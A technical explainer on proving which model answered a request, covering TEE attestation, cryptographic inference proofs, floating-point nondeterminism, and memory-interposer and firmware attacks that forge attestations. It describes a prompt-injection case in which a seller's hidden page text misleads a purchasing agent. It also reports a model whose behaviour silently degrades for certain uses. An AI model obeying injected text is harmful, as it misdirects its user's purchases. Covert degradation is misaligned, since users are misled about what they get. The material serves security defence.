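# Attestation and Cryptographic Proof for Neural-Network Inference, and Designs That Combine Them

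## What has to be shown about a model call, and what can count as evidence

Inference is the use of a trained neural network to compute an output from an input. Most people and companies who use large language models do not run the models themselves. They send a request to a provider, which runs the model and returns text. A user today cannot check that the text came from the model named on the screen, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), and even a high-quality answer is poor evidence of which model wrote it.

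Engineers have two main ways to supply better evidence. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor mode that isolates a program from the machine's owner, can report which program is running and sign the report. This takes little extra computing, but anyone who relies on the report must also trust the chip and its maker. A cryptographic proof can show that the arithmetic came out as the provider claims. It needs no trusted hardware, but it takes far more computing than the inference itself. Some designs combine the two, using trusted hardware for the network's arithmetic and a proof for the smaller program around it.

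### One step of a purchasing agent

Suppose an office runs a purchasing agent, a program that buys supplies without a person approving each order. The office gives it $500 and publishes a rule that it may never spend more than its balance. The agent needs toner, and three sellers offer a batch at $430, $465 and $540. It asks a hosted language model which offer to take, and then pays.

| Operation | Kind |
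|---|---|
| Fetch the three offers from the sellers' websites | Program logic |
| Fill a prompt template with the offers and the balance, and cut the text into tokens (the word fragments a language model works on) | Program logic |
| Run the network once for each token of the reply, to get a score for every possible next token | Tensor computation |
| Pick one token from each set of scores by a sampling rule | Simple arithmetic, on the border |
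| Join the tokens into text and read off the chosen offer | Program logic |
| Compare the price with the balance, and stop if it is higher | Program logic |
| Send the payment and record the new balance | Program logic |

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Tensor computation means the matrix products, attention and other array arithmetic inside it, and program logic is the ordinary code around the model. Nearly all the work is in the third row. The budget check is a single comparison, whereas Meta's Llama 4 Maverick uses roughly 17 billion parameters for each token, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and each parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition.

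The small part still needs its own evidence. If someone swaps the model and leaves the program alone, the agent may pick a worse offer, but it cannot spend more than $500. The right model gives no protection if someone edits the program, because the machine's operator can delete the check, or restore last week's balance and let the agent spend the same money twice.

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *VET Your Agent*. They define an agent as a core (the language model) plus a set of tools, and its execution trace as the sequence of outputs, tool calls and tool results. In many current agents, the model and the tools are outside services, and only the lightweight code that connects them runs on the operator's machine. Grigor and colleagues think this code is often the main target for attack.

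### The claim

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) expresses the claim about a model call as the equation y = F(W, x, r), where x is the prompt, W is the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), r is the random seed for sampling, and y is the reply. F is the whole procedure, consisting of the forward passes and the rules for picking tokens and stopping. The weights must match a public commitment (a short fingerprint that fixes them), and the server must not choose the seed.

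The purchasing agent needs one more equation on each side. Write s for the agent's state (here the $500 balance) and d for the data it fetched (the offers):

x = B(s, d)

y = F(W, x, r)

(a, s′) = A(s, d, y)

B is the published code that builds the prompt. A is the published code that parses the reply, checks the limit, and returns an action a and a new state s′. Together, the three equations mean that the committed weights produced this output from this exact input under this sampling rule, and that the program then acted on it as the published code specifies. The equations must also hold for the same values. If the evidence for the second equation concerns a different prompt from the one B built, each equation can hold separately and the agent can still buy the wrong toner.

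The condition on the seed matters because a model that samples at random may name the $430 offer on one run and the $465 offer on the next. Whoever picks the seed can rerun the model until a favoured seller wins, then show valid evidence for that run. Solberg derives the seed from a number that the client supplies, which works when client and provider are separate parties with no common interest. When the agent's own operator acts as the client, the number must come from a source the operator does not control.

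### How a provider can depart from the claim

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, catalogues the common shortcuts by which a provider with the full weights can save money:

- A smaller, older or distilled model (one trained to imitate the larger) answers instead, perhaps only when the servers are busy.
- The provider quantizes the model more heavily than it advertises, which means that it stores or computes numbers with fewer bits.
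- It skips layers, or uses fewer of the sub-networks ("experts") that the model would normally consult.
- It drops earlier parts of the context, so that one of the three offers never reaches the model.
- It alters the hidden system prompt, or lowers the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers.
- A cheap draft model proposes tokens, and the provider accepts them without the check by the large model that normally follows.
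- It returns a stored reply to an identical or similar request.

Song argues that none of this can be detected from the visible text when the rate of substitution is low. Someone with access to the server can also edit a reply before it is sent, changing "$430" to "$465" or cutting the answer short, though this saves no computation. Grigor and colleagues describe developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and others who allegedly manipulated outputs to advertise crypto tokens or authorise salary payouts.

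Some differences need no bad intent. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by its own summary of earlier work, found nothing sinister in the fact that identical open-weight models perform differently across providers: 

the gaps, as that 2025 paper notes, are consistent with different prompt templates, quantization and serving software. A provider can also change behaviour as a matter of policy. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable model in June 2026, the system card disclosed that a classifier would look for use in frontier model development and that the model's behaviour would then silently degrade, as Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* recounts. A commitment to the weights alone might not expose such a change. Song therefore has the provider commit to the number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule as well.

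### Who wants the evidence

The paying client is the obvious verifier, the party that checks the evidence. Outside evaluators know which model they tested but, as Help Net Security points out, cannot confirm that the public gets the same one. Regulators might require providers to serve only approved models, which Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) describes as one of the uses Anthropic proposes. An agent's counterparties may also need evidence. For example, a seller who loses the toner order may want to know that the published program chose a competitor, and a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) that releases the $465 may have to check this without a human.

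These verifiers have access to different information. The office knows its own prompt, but the losing seller should not see the competing offers. An auditor may check the call a year later, after the provider has retired the model. Evidence that is enough for the office today can therefore be useless to the seller or the auditor.

### What can count as evidence

A cryptographic hash is a short string, often 32 bytes, that a public procedure computes from data of any length. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Only the holder of a private key can produce its digital signature on a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that signature. A provider could hash every prompt and reply and sign the pair. It could not later deny what it sent, but the client would still have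 to trust it about which model ran. Song rejects such receipts because they come from the party under suspicion.

A commitment fixes data so that its owner cannot change it afterwards. For an open-weight model, a hash-based commitment suffices, and anyone who downloads the weights can recompute it. For a closed model, the provider mixes in secret randomness so that the commitment reveals nothing about the weights. A commitment only identifies a particular set of weights. To tie the served model to the tested one, an evaluator needs evidence, both during testing and during serving, that the model in use matches the same commitment.

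Attestation adds a signer other than the provider. The hardware records a hash of the code and configuration in the TEE, called the measurement, and signs it with a key that chains back to the chip maker. The client can compare the measurement with published source code and work out what that code does with prompts, weights and replies. This conclusion depends on the security of the chip, its firmware and its keys.

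A succinct proof is a file that lets a verifier check that y = F(W, x, r) with far less computation than running F again. Its central property is soundness, which means that a verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability, however the provider cheats. Completeness means that the verifier accepts an honest provider's proof. A proof has zero knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, which lets a client check a closed model without learning its weights. A proof can be sound without having zero knowledge. Solberg's proofs do not have zero knowledge and would leak closed weights after about 20,000 uses, so they suit open-weight models. For code such as A and B, a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) can produce a proof from an ordinary compiled program.

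A succinct proof concerns a relation between values. Song notes that the provider therefore need only possess a compliant computation, no matter which machine ran it or when, but saves nothing by producing one afterwards, since that takes at least as much work as honest inference. For the office, a proof of A shows which payment the published code calls for, but not whether anyone sent it.

The simplest check is re-execution, in which the verifier runs the model again and compares the outputs. The verifier needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed, which the client of a closed model does not have. The check also works only if a second honest run gives the same output as the first.

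### Why an honest second run can differ

Neural networks mostly run on floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round away the rest. Each addition rounds its result, so the order of additions can affect the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. The next BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078125, so a result between 1 and about 1.0039 rounds down to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, which is enough to make the total round up to 1.0078125. If either small number is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when the other is added.

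The same server may add numbers in a different order because the batch size changes, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A server groups requests from many users and runs them together, and the kernel (the GPU routine for one operation) may split a long sum across several cores when the batch is small and keep it on one core when the batch is large. The result therefore depends on other users' traffic, which the client never sees. In one test, the first row of a 2,048-row matrix product differed by as much as 1,669 in a single entry when the GPU computed that row alone. The test's inputs make large terms cancel, which exaggerates the gap, but the mechanism is general. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), on the automated writing of GPU kernels, likewise treats batch-dependent variation as the main concern. A common alternative explanation is that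 parallel GPU cores finish in an unpredictable sequence, and Yuan and colleagues also write that thread scheduling determines the order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes this because a language model's forward pass needs no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first, and a thousand repetitions of one matrix product on a GPU gave identical bits.

Most such differences leave the reply unchanged, but they can change it where two tokens nearly tie. Yuan and colleagues show two runs that agree up to a point where the first gives "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gives "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. After that point the answers differ. They ran four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always taking the highest-scoring token. For one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, running in BF16, the standard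 deviation was 9.15 percentage points for accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems and about 9,200 tokens for answer length. With 32-bit numbers, both standard deviations fell to zero. The non-reasoning models varied much less. Still, if the purchasing agent's model gives the $430 and $465 offers nearly equal probability, rerunning the same model on the same input may pick the other seller, and a verifier who demands an exact match would accuse an honest provider.

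One remedy is to fix the order of addition with batch-invariant kernels. *DiFR* (2025) observes that a verifier can then rerun a call once and require an exact match if the model, software and device are all the same, but real deployments mix GPU types and kernels. Batch-invariant kernels also slow inference substantially, according to *LLM-42* (2026), which suggests that this may be why deterministic inference is still used mostly for debugging and verification. However, *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving frameworks have begun to adopt these kernels.

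Solberg instead replaces the network with an integer model, a version that uses exact integer arithmetic, and requires the server to run it. Exact sums do not depend on order, so this removes the difficulty, but the integer model is a different function from the floating-point one. Anthropic's proof prototype, FlashProve, takes the same approach. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's top-scoring token at every position. The mismatches came from the difference in arithmetic rather than from any provider cheating.

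Song keeps floating point and accepts values within a stated tolerance, but any tolerance wide enough for the rounding differences of an honest run also admits shortcuts with equally small effects. Attestation largely avoids this problem because it identifies the program and doesn't check the rounding. "The same computation" can therefore mean the same program, the same bits, the same integer function or a close enough result, and evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for another.

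### What faithful execution leaves open

Even if all three equations hold, the agent may make a bad choice by buying the $465 toner. A false answer can carry a valid proof, as menow.fr's *Anthropic veut prouver quelle IA vous répond, sans dévoiler son modèle* stresses, because the proof checks the execution and not the facts. Evaluation is needed to determine whether the committed model is good at comparing offers.

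The offers may be false too. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs, and Grigor and colleagues assume that outside services behave as specified. Their framework can use notarized transcripts of web connections, which show that a particular website sent a particular text. The office would know that the seller advertised toner at $465, but not whether the seller has any. Grigor and colleagues also don't guarantee that results arrive. An operator can delay or suppress an answer, and the office can authenticate only what it receives.

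The input may also contain instructions. In an attack known as prompt injection, the $465 seller could hide a line in its product description telling any AI system that reads the page that the cheaper offer has expired. The published program copies the line into the prompt, and the committed model treats the cheaper offer as expired. The price is below $500, so the payment goes through and every check passes. If the evidence includes a commitment to the exact prompt, an auditor who later obtains the text can at least find the line. With a transcript of the seller's page, the auditor can also tell whether the seller or the agent's operator put it there.

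## How trusted hardware attests a forward pass

A client of an attested service checks a short signature on each reply. That signature counts as evidence because of a chain of earlier steps, which begins in the factory that makes the GPU.

### From the factory key to the signed reply

NVIDIA burns a unique private key into fuses on every GPU that supports confidential computing, and software cannot read or change it. NVIDIA publishes few details about how the H100 GPU uses this key, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the process in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, partly by intercepting traffic between the driver and the chip. When the GPU starts, it derives a second key, the attestation key, from the fused key and hashes of its firmware, then uses the fused key to certify the attestation key. A chain of further certificates leads up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier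 uses its own copy of the root certificate, since a compromised driver could supply a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

In this mode, the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host never has. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. An ordinary operating system and serving program can run inside. The virtual machine holds the prompt, the weights and the code before they reach the GPU, and it configures the GPU. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine therefore defeats the GPU's protection as well.

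Measured boot records what the virtual machine runs. Each stage of the start-up hashes the next component before handing over to it, and adds the hash to a register R that software can extend but not overwrite:

R ← H(R ‖ H(component))

H is a cryptographic hash and ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on every component and on their order, so a program that loads later cannot erase the record of an earlier one. The GPU's security processors instead start with secure boot, in which each processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the next one's firmware and stops if the check fails. The signature shows that NVIDIA approved the firmware, and hashes in the GPU's later report identify its version.

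The link between CPU and GPU runs through hardware that the host controls. NVIDIA's driver in the virtual machine therefore agrees on a master secret with a processor on the GPU, and both derive separate keys from it for the different channels. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the sender encrypts the data and places it in a shared staging buffer, and the receiver copies it out, checks it and decrypts it. A counter advances with every message, so a replayed message fails the check. The GPU also hides most of its control registers from the host. When Gu and colleagues read the whole register window of an H100 in confidential mode, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values whose function NVIDIA has not documented.

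The verifier now asks for a signed statement from the CPU about the virtual machine, called a quote, and a signed report from the GPU. It sends a fresh random number (a nonce) with the request so that nobody can answer with an old quote. An H100's report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The verifier looks up the driver and firmware versions, downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of expected hashes for them, and rejects the GPU if any record differs. NVIDIA also runs a service that checks the CPU and GPU evidence together.

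NVIDIA cannot supply reference values for a provider's own software. The AI company Cohere's encrypted hosting service, described in its *Security Model*, uses an open-source build process that outsiders can audit and that registers the resulting measurements. The client library in Phala's *Private Inference*, a commercial service, checks the quote on the client's machine and lets the caller specify which hashes to accept. A matching hash shows only that the code has not changed, so someone still has to read the code behind it.

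This evidence describes the machine before it has answered anything. To extend it to replies, the measured program generates a key pair inside the virtual machine and puts a hash of the public key into a field of the quote that the processor leaves free. The private key stays in protected memory, so a verifier who accepts the quote can attribute any signature made with it to the measured program. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that services bind encryption keys the same way, so that a client can encrypt a prompt to one particular environment. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype in which the client exchanges fresh keys with the TEE for every session and then requests attestation from the TEE.

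The program signs a message, called the signed inference record, about each model call. Attestation itself typically happens once, at startup, and NVIDIA says it adds no delay to individual requests.

### What the measurement covers

The checks described so far do not identify the model. The GPU's report covers firmware and configuration, and the virtual machine's measurement covers the code and settings loaded at boot. The virtual machine usually loads the weights later, from a disk or a network, and it may load the tokenizer, hidden system prompt and sampling settings then too. If a provider's published serving program reads weights from whatever folder the operator names, the operator can substitute a smaller model without changing the measurement or causing any of these checks to fail.

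The measured code can close this gap by hashing the weight files as it loads them. It can compare the result with a value fixed in its measured configuration, in which case each model has its own measurement. Or it can accept any weights and put their hash into each signed record, which lets a provider change models without publishing a new build. With either method, a reader of the code must confirm that the GPU uses the same bytes that were hashed and that those bytes stay the same afterwards. Miller (2026) notes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that SGLang, a widely used serving program, has a route for updating weights while it runs. The measured configuration has to disable such a route, or the program has to compute a new hash after every update.

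Encrypting the weights does not show the client which weights are in use. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which a key server releases the decryption key only to a virtual machine that has passed attestation. This prevents someone who controls the host from stealing the model. But a provider that owns both a large model and a small one, and also runs the key server, can release either model's key.

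*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a small trusted loader that decrypts data, sends it to the accelerator and returns encrypted results. The loader runs only programs that Anthropic's build server has signed, and it does not depend on the model's architecture. Most of the serving code stays outside the loader and can change often. An attestation of the loader would support a claim about who can read the prompt, but not about which model produced the output. To support y = F(W, x, r) as well, the loader would have to hash the weights and the signed program and include both hashes in a record of the call.

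### Two versions of a signed inference record

When the purchasing agent asks for advice on the three toner offers, the same genuine TEE could validly sign either of the two records below.

| Field | Inadequate record | Adequate record |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Missing | Hash of the attestation evidence for the signing key |
| Model | The name "large-v3", copied from a settings file | Hashes of the weights, tokenizer and number formats, which the measured code computed itself |
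| Input | Hash of the user's message | Commitment to the full token sequence, including the hidden system prompt and the offers |
| Sampling | Missing | Temperature and other settings, length limit, and the seed with its source |
| Output | Hash of the reply text | Commitment to the output tokens, and the reason generation stopped |
| Order | Time of day | The client's nonce, a call number and the hash of the previous record |

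With the inadequate record, the operator can load a small model and leave the name in the settings file unchanged. It can add a system prompt that favours the $465 seller without changing the user's message or its hash. It can also ask ten times and present only the reply it likes. With the adequate record, anyone who knows the expected hashes can detect the first two changes. The office can tell that records are missing if it sees call number 10 without the nine before it, at least as long as the counter survives a restart. The nonce prevents the operator from presenting last week's reply as today's, and the stop reason shows whether a length limit cut the answer short.

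The input and output fields need secret randomness, as a commitment to closed weights does, because a plain hash can leak a short text. A losing seller who knows the prompt template and two of the prices could try likely values for the third until the hash matches. The office can still reveal the prompt and the random value only to an auditor. A later proof about the program around the model can use the same commitments to refer to this exact call.

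The measured code fills in every field of the record, so the verifier has to check the source code as well as the format. A "weights" field, for example, proves little if the code copies its value from the settings file. An auditor checking the record a year later also needs the original evidence, the reference values and the published code. Miller describes public logs that keep certificates and code changes for this purpose.

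### What confidential mode costs

Signing each reply takes little computation. Most of the measured overhead comes from running the GPU in confidential mode, and this overhead varies widely with the setup.

NVIDIA says its Blackwell GPUs perform nearly identically in this mode, at up to 98% of normal. It tested a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on its HGX B300 system with 14 combinations of input length and number of simultaneous requests. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, and by more than 2% in 12 of the 14 combinations, so the advertised 98% is close to the best case.

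Three groups outside NVIDIA have measured the performance overhead of confidential computing. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), produced with some support from Intel, compares CPU and GPU TEEs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) comes from Anonym, a Mozilla company, and uses a Google Cloud machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares performance with confidential mode on and off on one host with eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology.

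| Source | Hardware | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 on Azure | Llama2 7B, various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 16–64 simultaneous requests | 34–39% |
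| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 2,048-token replies | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned software | The same model, 256-token replies | 14.4% |

The baseline in each row is the same type of GPU in normal operation. Wang and colleagues report larger gaps, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference by the confidential figure instead of the normal one. They also found that the first token took 21.8% longer to arrive for Mistral and 27.8% longer for Qwen. Their machine had Secure Boot switched off, so the results are not from a fully secured installation. They did no low-level profiling, so the difference from the other H100 result is unexplained.

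On CPUs alone, Chrapek and colleagues measured an overhead of 5.5–10.7% for Llama2 under TDX on a single processor, compared with the bare machine. Part of that overhead comes from virtualization itself, since TDX added 3.0–7.0% over an ordinary virtual machine. Across two processors, the overhead rose to 12–24%. Even so, for small batches and short inputs, a confidential GPU could cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU TEE, though the CPU's cost advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128.

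Small batches suffer because confidential mode adds a fixed delay to every command that the CPU sends to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 microseconds more for each kernel launch. If generating one token for every request in the batch takes n launches, the extra time is roughly

n × 12 microseconds

however many requests the batch holds. In their test of a 9-billion-parameter model with a batch of 8, each step took 4.5 milliseconds normally and 6.8 in confidential mode, and about 185 launches account for the difference. A bigger batch needs the same number of launches but does more work in each, so the delay becomes a smaller share. Software can also record a whole step in advance and submit it as one command. In a synthetic test this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

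Overhead grows with the amount of traffic between the CPU and GPU, because all of it has to pass through the encrypted staging buffer. The B200 setup used only about one CPU core at a time to encrypt data for each GPU, which limited the link to around 10 gigabytes per second. Weights that stay on the GPU cross the link only once, at startup. A server that keeps part of the weights or the model's working memory on the CPU side is slowed by these transfers repeatedly.

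Even tiny transfers can slow inference. Standard SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU begins the next step, but in confidential mode the GPU waits for the copy, which caused the 34–39% loss in the table. After Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker thread, the loss on a single GPU fell below 1% in most tests and was 6.5% at worst. *EnclaveX* (2026) also found, on a different GPU, the H200, that the penalty shrinks as batches and inputs grow.

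### Models that need several GPUs

Early software for the H100 allowed only one confidential GPU per virtual machine. A later mode, Protected PCIe, allows several, but Gu and colleagues report that it does not encrypt traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. NVIDIA's B200 and B300 systems encrypt NVLink for up to eight GPUs.

This encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by roughly 10–18% in Asad and Grunseid's tests. The effect on inference was smaller because the GPUs spend only part of their time exchanging data. Using four GPUs instead of eight for MiniMax-M2.7 reduced the loss from about 3% to 1.5%, with 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. The GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt, and a long reply spreads that overhead over more tokens. The purchasing agent, which sends several offers and needs only a brief answer, is closer to the 14.4% case than to the 3% one.

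Confidential mode slows transfers between machines because it blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so data must pass through the CPUs at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second for this route, compared with 40 without confidential mode. Intel and AMD have designed ways for an attested device to access a virtual machine's private memory directly, which would remove the staging buffer, but *EnclaveX* notes that NVIDIA's confidential GPUs do not support them yet.

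### Who offers attested inference

Several smaller providers now sell attested inference. Miller lists Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, which resells protected models run by others. Phala returns signed receipts with its responses. The marketplace OpenRouter sent Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day until 11 November 2026, when it cut Phala off after a security incident. Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted runs models in a confidential virtual machine and uses Intel's attestation service to appraise the evidence. Cohere's security documentation lists Cohere itself among the parties that the client need not trust.

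Others supply parts that companies can use to build their own services. Google Cloud offers a software kit that checks the attestation of an inference server in a TEE before connecting a client to it. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes work with the Tinfoil community on private use of proprietary models. Apple, Google and Meta run private AI clouds for their own products, according to the forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*.

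Most of these services advertise privacy, meaning the provider cannot read the prompt. The contents of the record determine whether a client also learns which weights produced the answer.

OpenAI's published plans also concern privacy. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previews Private Safety Processing, a system in which customers control the encrypted storage, an automated process reviews the content for safety, and OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer shares more. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, an OpenAI talk at the USENIX Security conference, Tetali argues that confidential computing and remote attestation can give strong guarantees about how a cloud service handles data. The evidence for a plan to offer private inference is second-hand. Miller links to a November 2026 post on X in which OpenAI said it was testing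 private inference.

Anthropic called its 2025 loader design early research and said it was "too soon to forecast" what features might follow. The design takes its evidence from a trusted platform module, a component that stores the hashes from measured boot, because not all accelerators fully support confidential computing. Anthropic also said that, for now, it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the data centres and the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines. A client would therefore have to trust those providers as well as the hardware.

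## How attestation fails

A client that accepts an attestation can still be wrong about what produced the reply it received. If someone has stolen the signing key or made the hardware sign a false measurement, the client wrongly accepts that the published program ran in a TEE. If the attestation is genuine but incomplete, the client treats it as covering the whole service, although other code or data can still change the reply. A client that skips a check may trust evidence that is out of date or that nobody has compared with the published code.

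### Attacks through the memory chips

A protected program keeps most of its data in memory chips outside the processor, so the processor encrypts whatever it stores there. Intel's earlier TEE for PCs also detected altered or outdated contents, but it supported only 512 MB. Server processors support up to 1 TB and gave up those guarantees, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, explain. In simplified form, data m at memory address a becomes the ciphertext

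c = E(k, a, m)

where k is a key that stays in the processor. The formula contains no counter or random value. The same data at the same address therefore always gives the same ciphertext, and someone who watches the memory traffic can recognise a value when it recurs. An old ciphertext also still decrypts correctly, so the processor cannot tell whether it has read the latest value.

Researchers published three attacks on this weakness in 2025 and another in September 2026. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that an attacker fits between a memory module and the server. The details of WireTap below come from SecurityWeek, and those of Battering RAM come from Keysight (2025). DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. SGX is Intel's TEE for single applications, and TDX relies on it to sign quotes.

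| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory and TEEs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR4; Intel SGX | Breaks SGX attestation |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under $50 | DDR4; Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Reads and changes SGX memory; falsifies AMD attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5; Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Extracts Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program on AMD |
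| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | DDR5; Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Forges TDX measurements; interferes with AMD virtual machines |

TEE.fail also requires control of the host's operating system, which a provider has on its own servers. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account that says the attack takes three minutes. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key an Intel processor uses to certify its attestation keys. They could then sign quotes containing any measurement they chose, on a computer without TEE protection. Intel's status for the compromised machine was "UpToDate", so even a client that checked everything would have accepted the forged quotes.

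The attack also defeated GPU attestation, without breaking the GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a language-model application with no TEE protection. A provider could deceive a client in the same way. It could run a small model, copy the large model's hashes into a complete inference record and sign it, and every field would look right. One stolen key is enough for any number of such servers. If the client accepts every genuine Intel processor, the attacker can take the key from a machine bought for the purpose.

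DDRop forges an attestation without stealing a key. Its interposer discards selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data that the attacker chose. In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues started a virtual machine with a backdoor and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. Intel's firmware then issued a valid report containing the false measurement. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The attack has a more limited effect on AMD.

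### Software attacks on AMD's reports

A provider may be able to defeat attestation without opening the server. Fabricked, an attack that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026, uses only the motherboard firmware, which the cloud provider controls. It can read the memory of AMD confidential virtual machines and forge their attestation reports, and it succeeds every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD has since released firmware updates.

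Whether an update protects the client depends on how AMD ties its signing keys to firmware versions. The chip holds a root seed, k(255), and the secret for each lower version is a hash of the one above it. Leaving out some details, the rule is

k(v − 1) = H(k(v))

Firmware at version v receives a secret, k(v), from which it can compute the secrets of older versions but not of newer ones. An attacker who takes over old firmware therefore cannot sign as the new version. A client that requires the fixed version can reject reports from servers still running the vulnerable one.

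This protection fails on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from a Milan chip using only software. Anyone with the seed can compute every k(v) and forge a report for whichever firmware version the client demands. The attacker must control the host and be able to replace its firmware, as a provider that owns the server can. Requiring a minimum firmware version doesn't help once a chip's seed has leaked, so a cautious client would reject Milan processors altogether.

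### From a leaked secret to a false record

TEE.fail's interposer only reads data. If it had exposed a prompt, confidentiality would have been lost, but the reply would still have been correct. It instead exposed a signing key, which compromised integrity because clients can no longer tell false statements from true ones. The key need not belong to the chip maker. Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from a program inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. A provider that extracted the key its serving program uses to sign inference records could forge those records without AMD's own keys.

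Other leaks do not lead to forgery. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) built TDXRay, a program that runs on the host and reconstructs prompts processed inside Intel TDX by observing which memory the tokenizer uses. GPU protection does not help, because the CPU tokenizes the prompt before the GPU receives anything. An operator could learn all three toner offers this way, but the record of the call would remain true. Hornetz and colleagues found the weakness in all three Xeon processors they tested. As a remedy, they wrote a tokenizer whose memory accesses do not depend on the text, and they report that its overhead is acceptable.

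A loss of integrity usually leads to a loss of confidentiality too. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that privacy depends on the integrity of the code, because a program that sends its data elsewhere exposes that data without breaking the encryption.

### When the operator is the adversary

Intel and AMD consider interposer attacks out of scope for their products because they require physical access. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against someone with such access. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms the same position for DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations,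 because physical attacks are out of scope. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. These exclusions also matter for attested GPU inference, because NVIDIA's confidential mode needs an Intel or AMD virtual machine.

Intel recommended a stronger memory mode, with cryptographic integrity checks, against attacks like Battering RAM. In that mode, DDRop can no longer tamper with other people's virtual machines, but it can still forge the measurement of the attacker's own. That is enough for a provider to pass off a different program as the published one, because the provider only has to forge the measurement of its own virtual machine.

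Intel and AMD exclude physical access from their threat models. This is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud and fears remote intruders. It is much less reasonable when a client wants evidence against a provider that owns the servers, because that provider has physical access to them. Chuang and colleagues describe the same problem in blockchain networks, where anyone with a valid attestation can join from any location. They showed that a malicious operator in one such network, BuilderNet, which processes millions of dollars a month, could profit from advance knowledge of its transactions without being detected.

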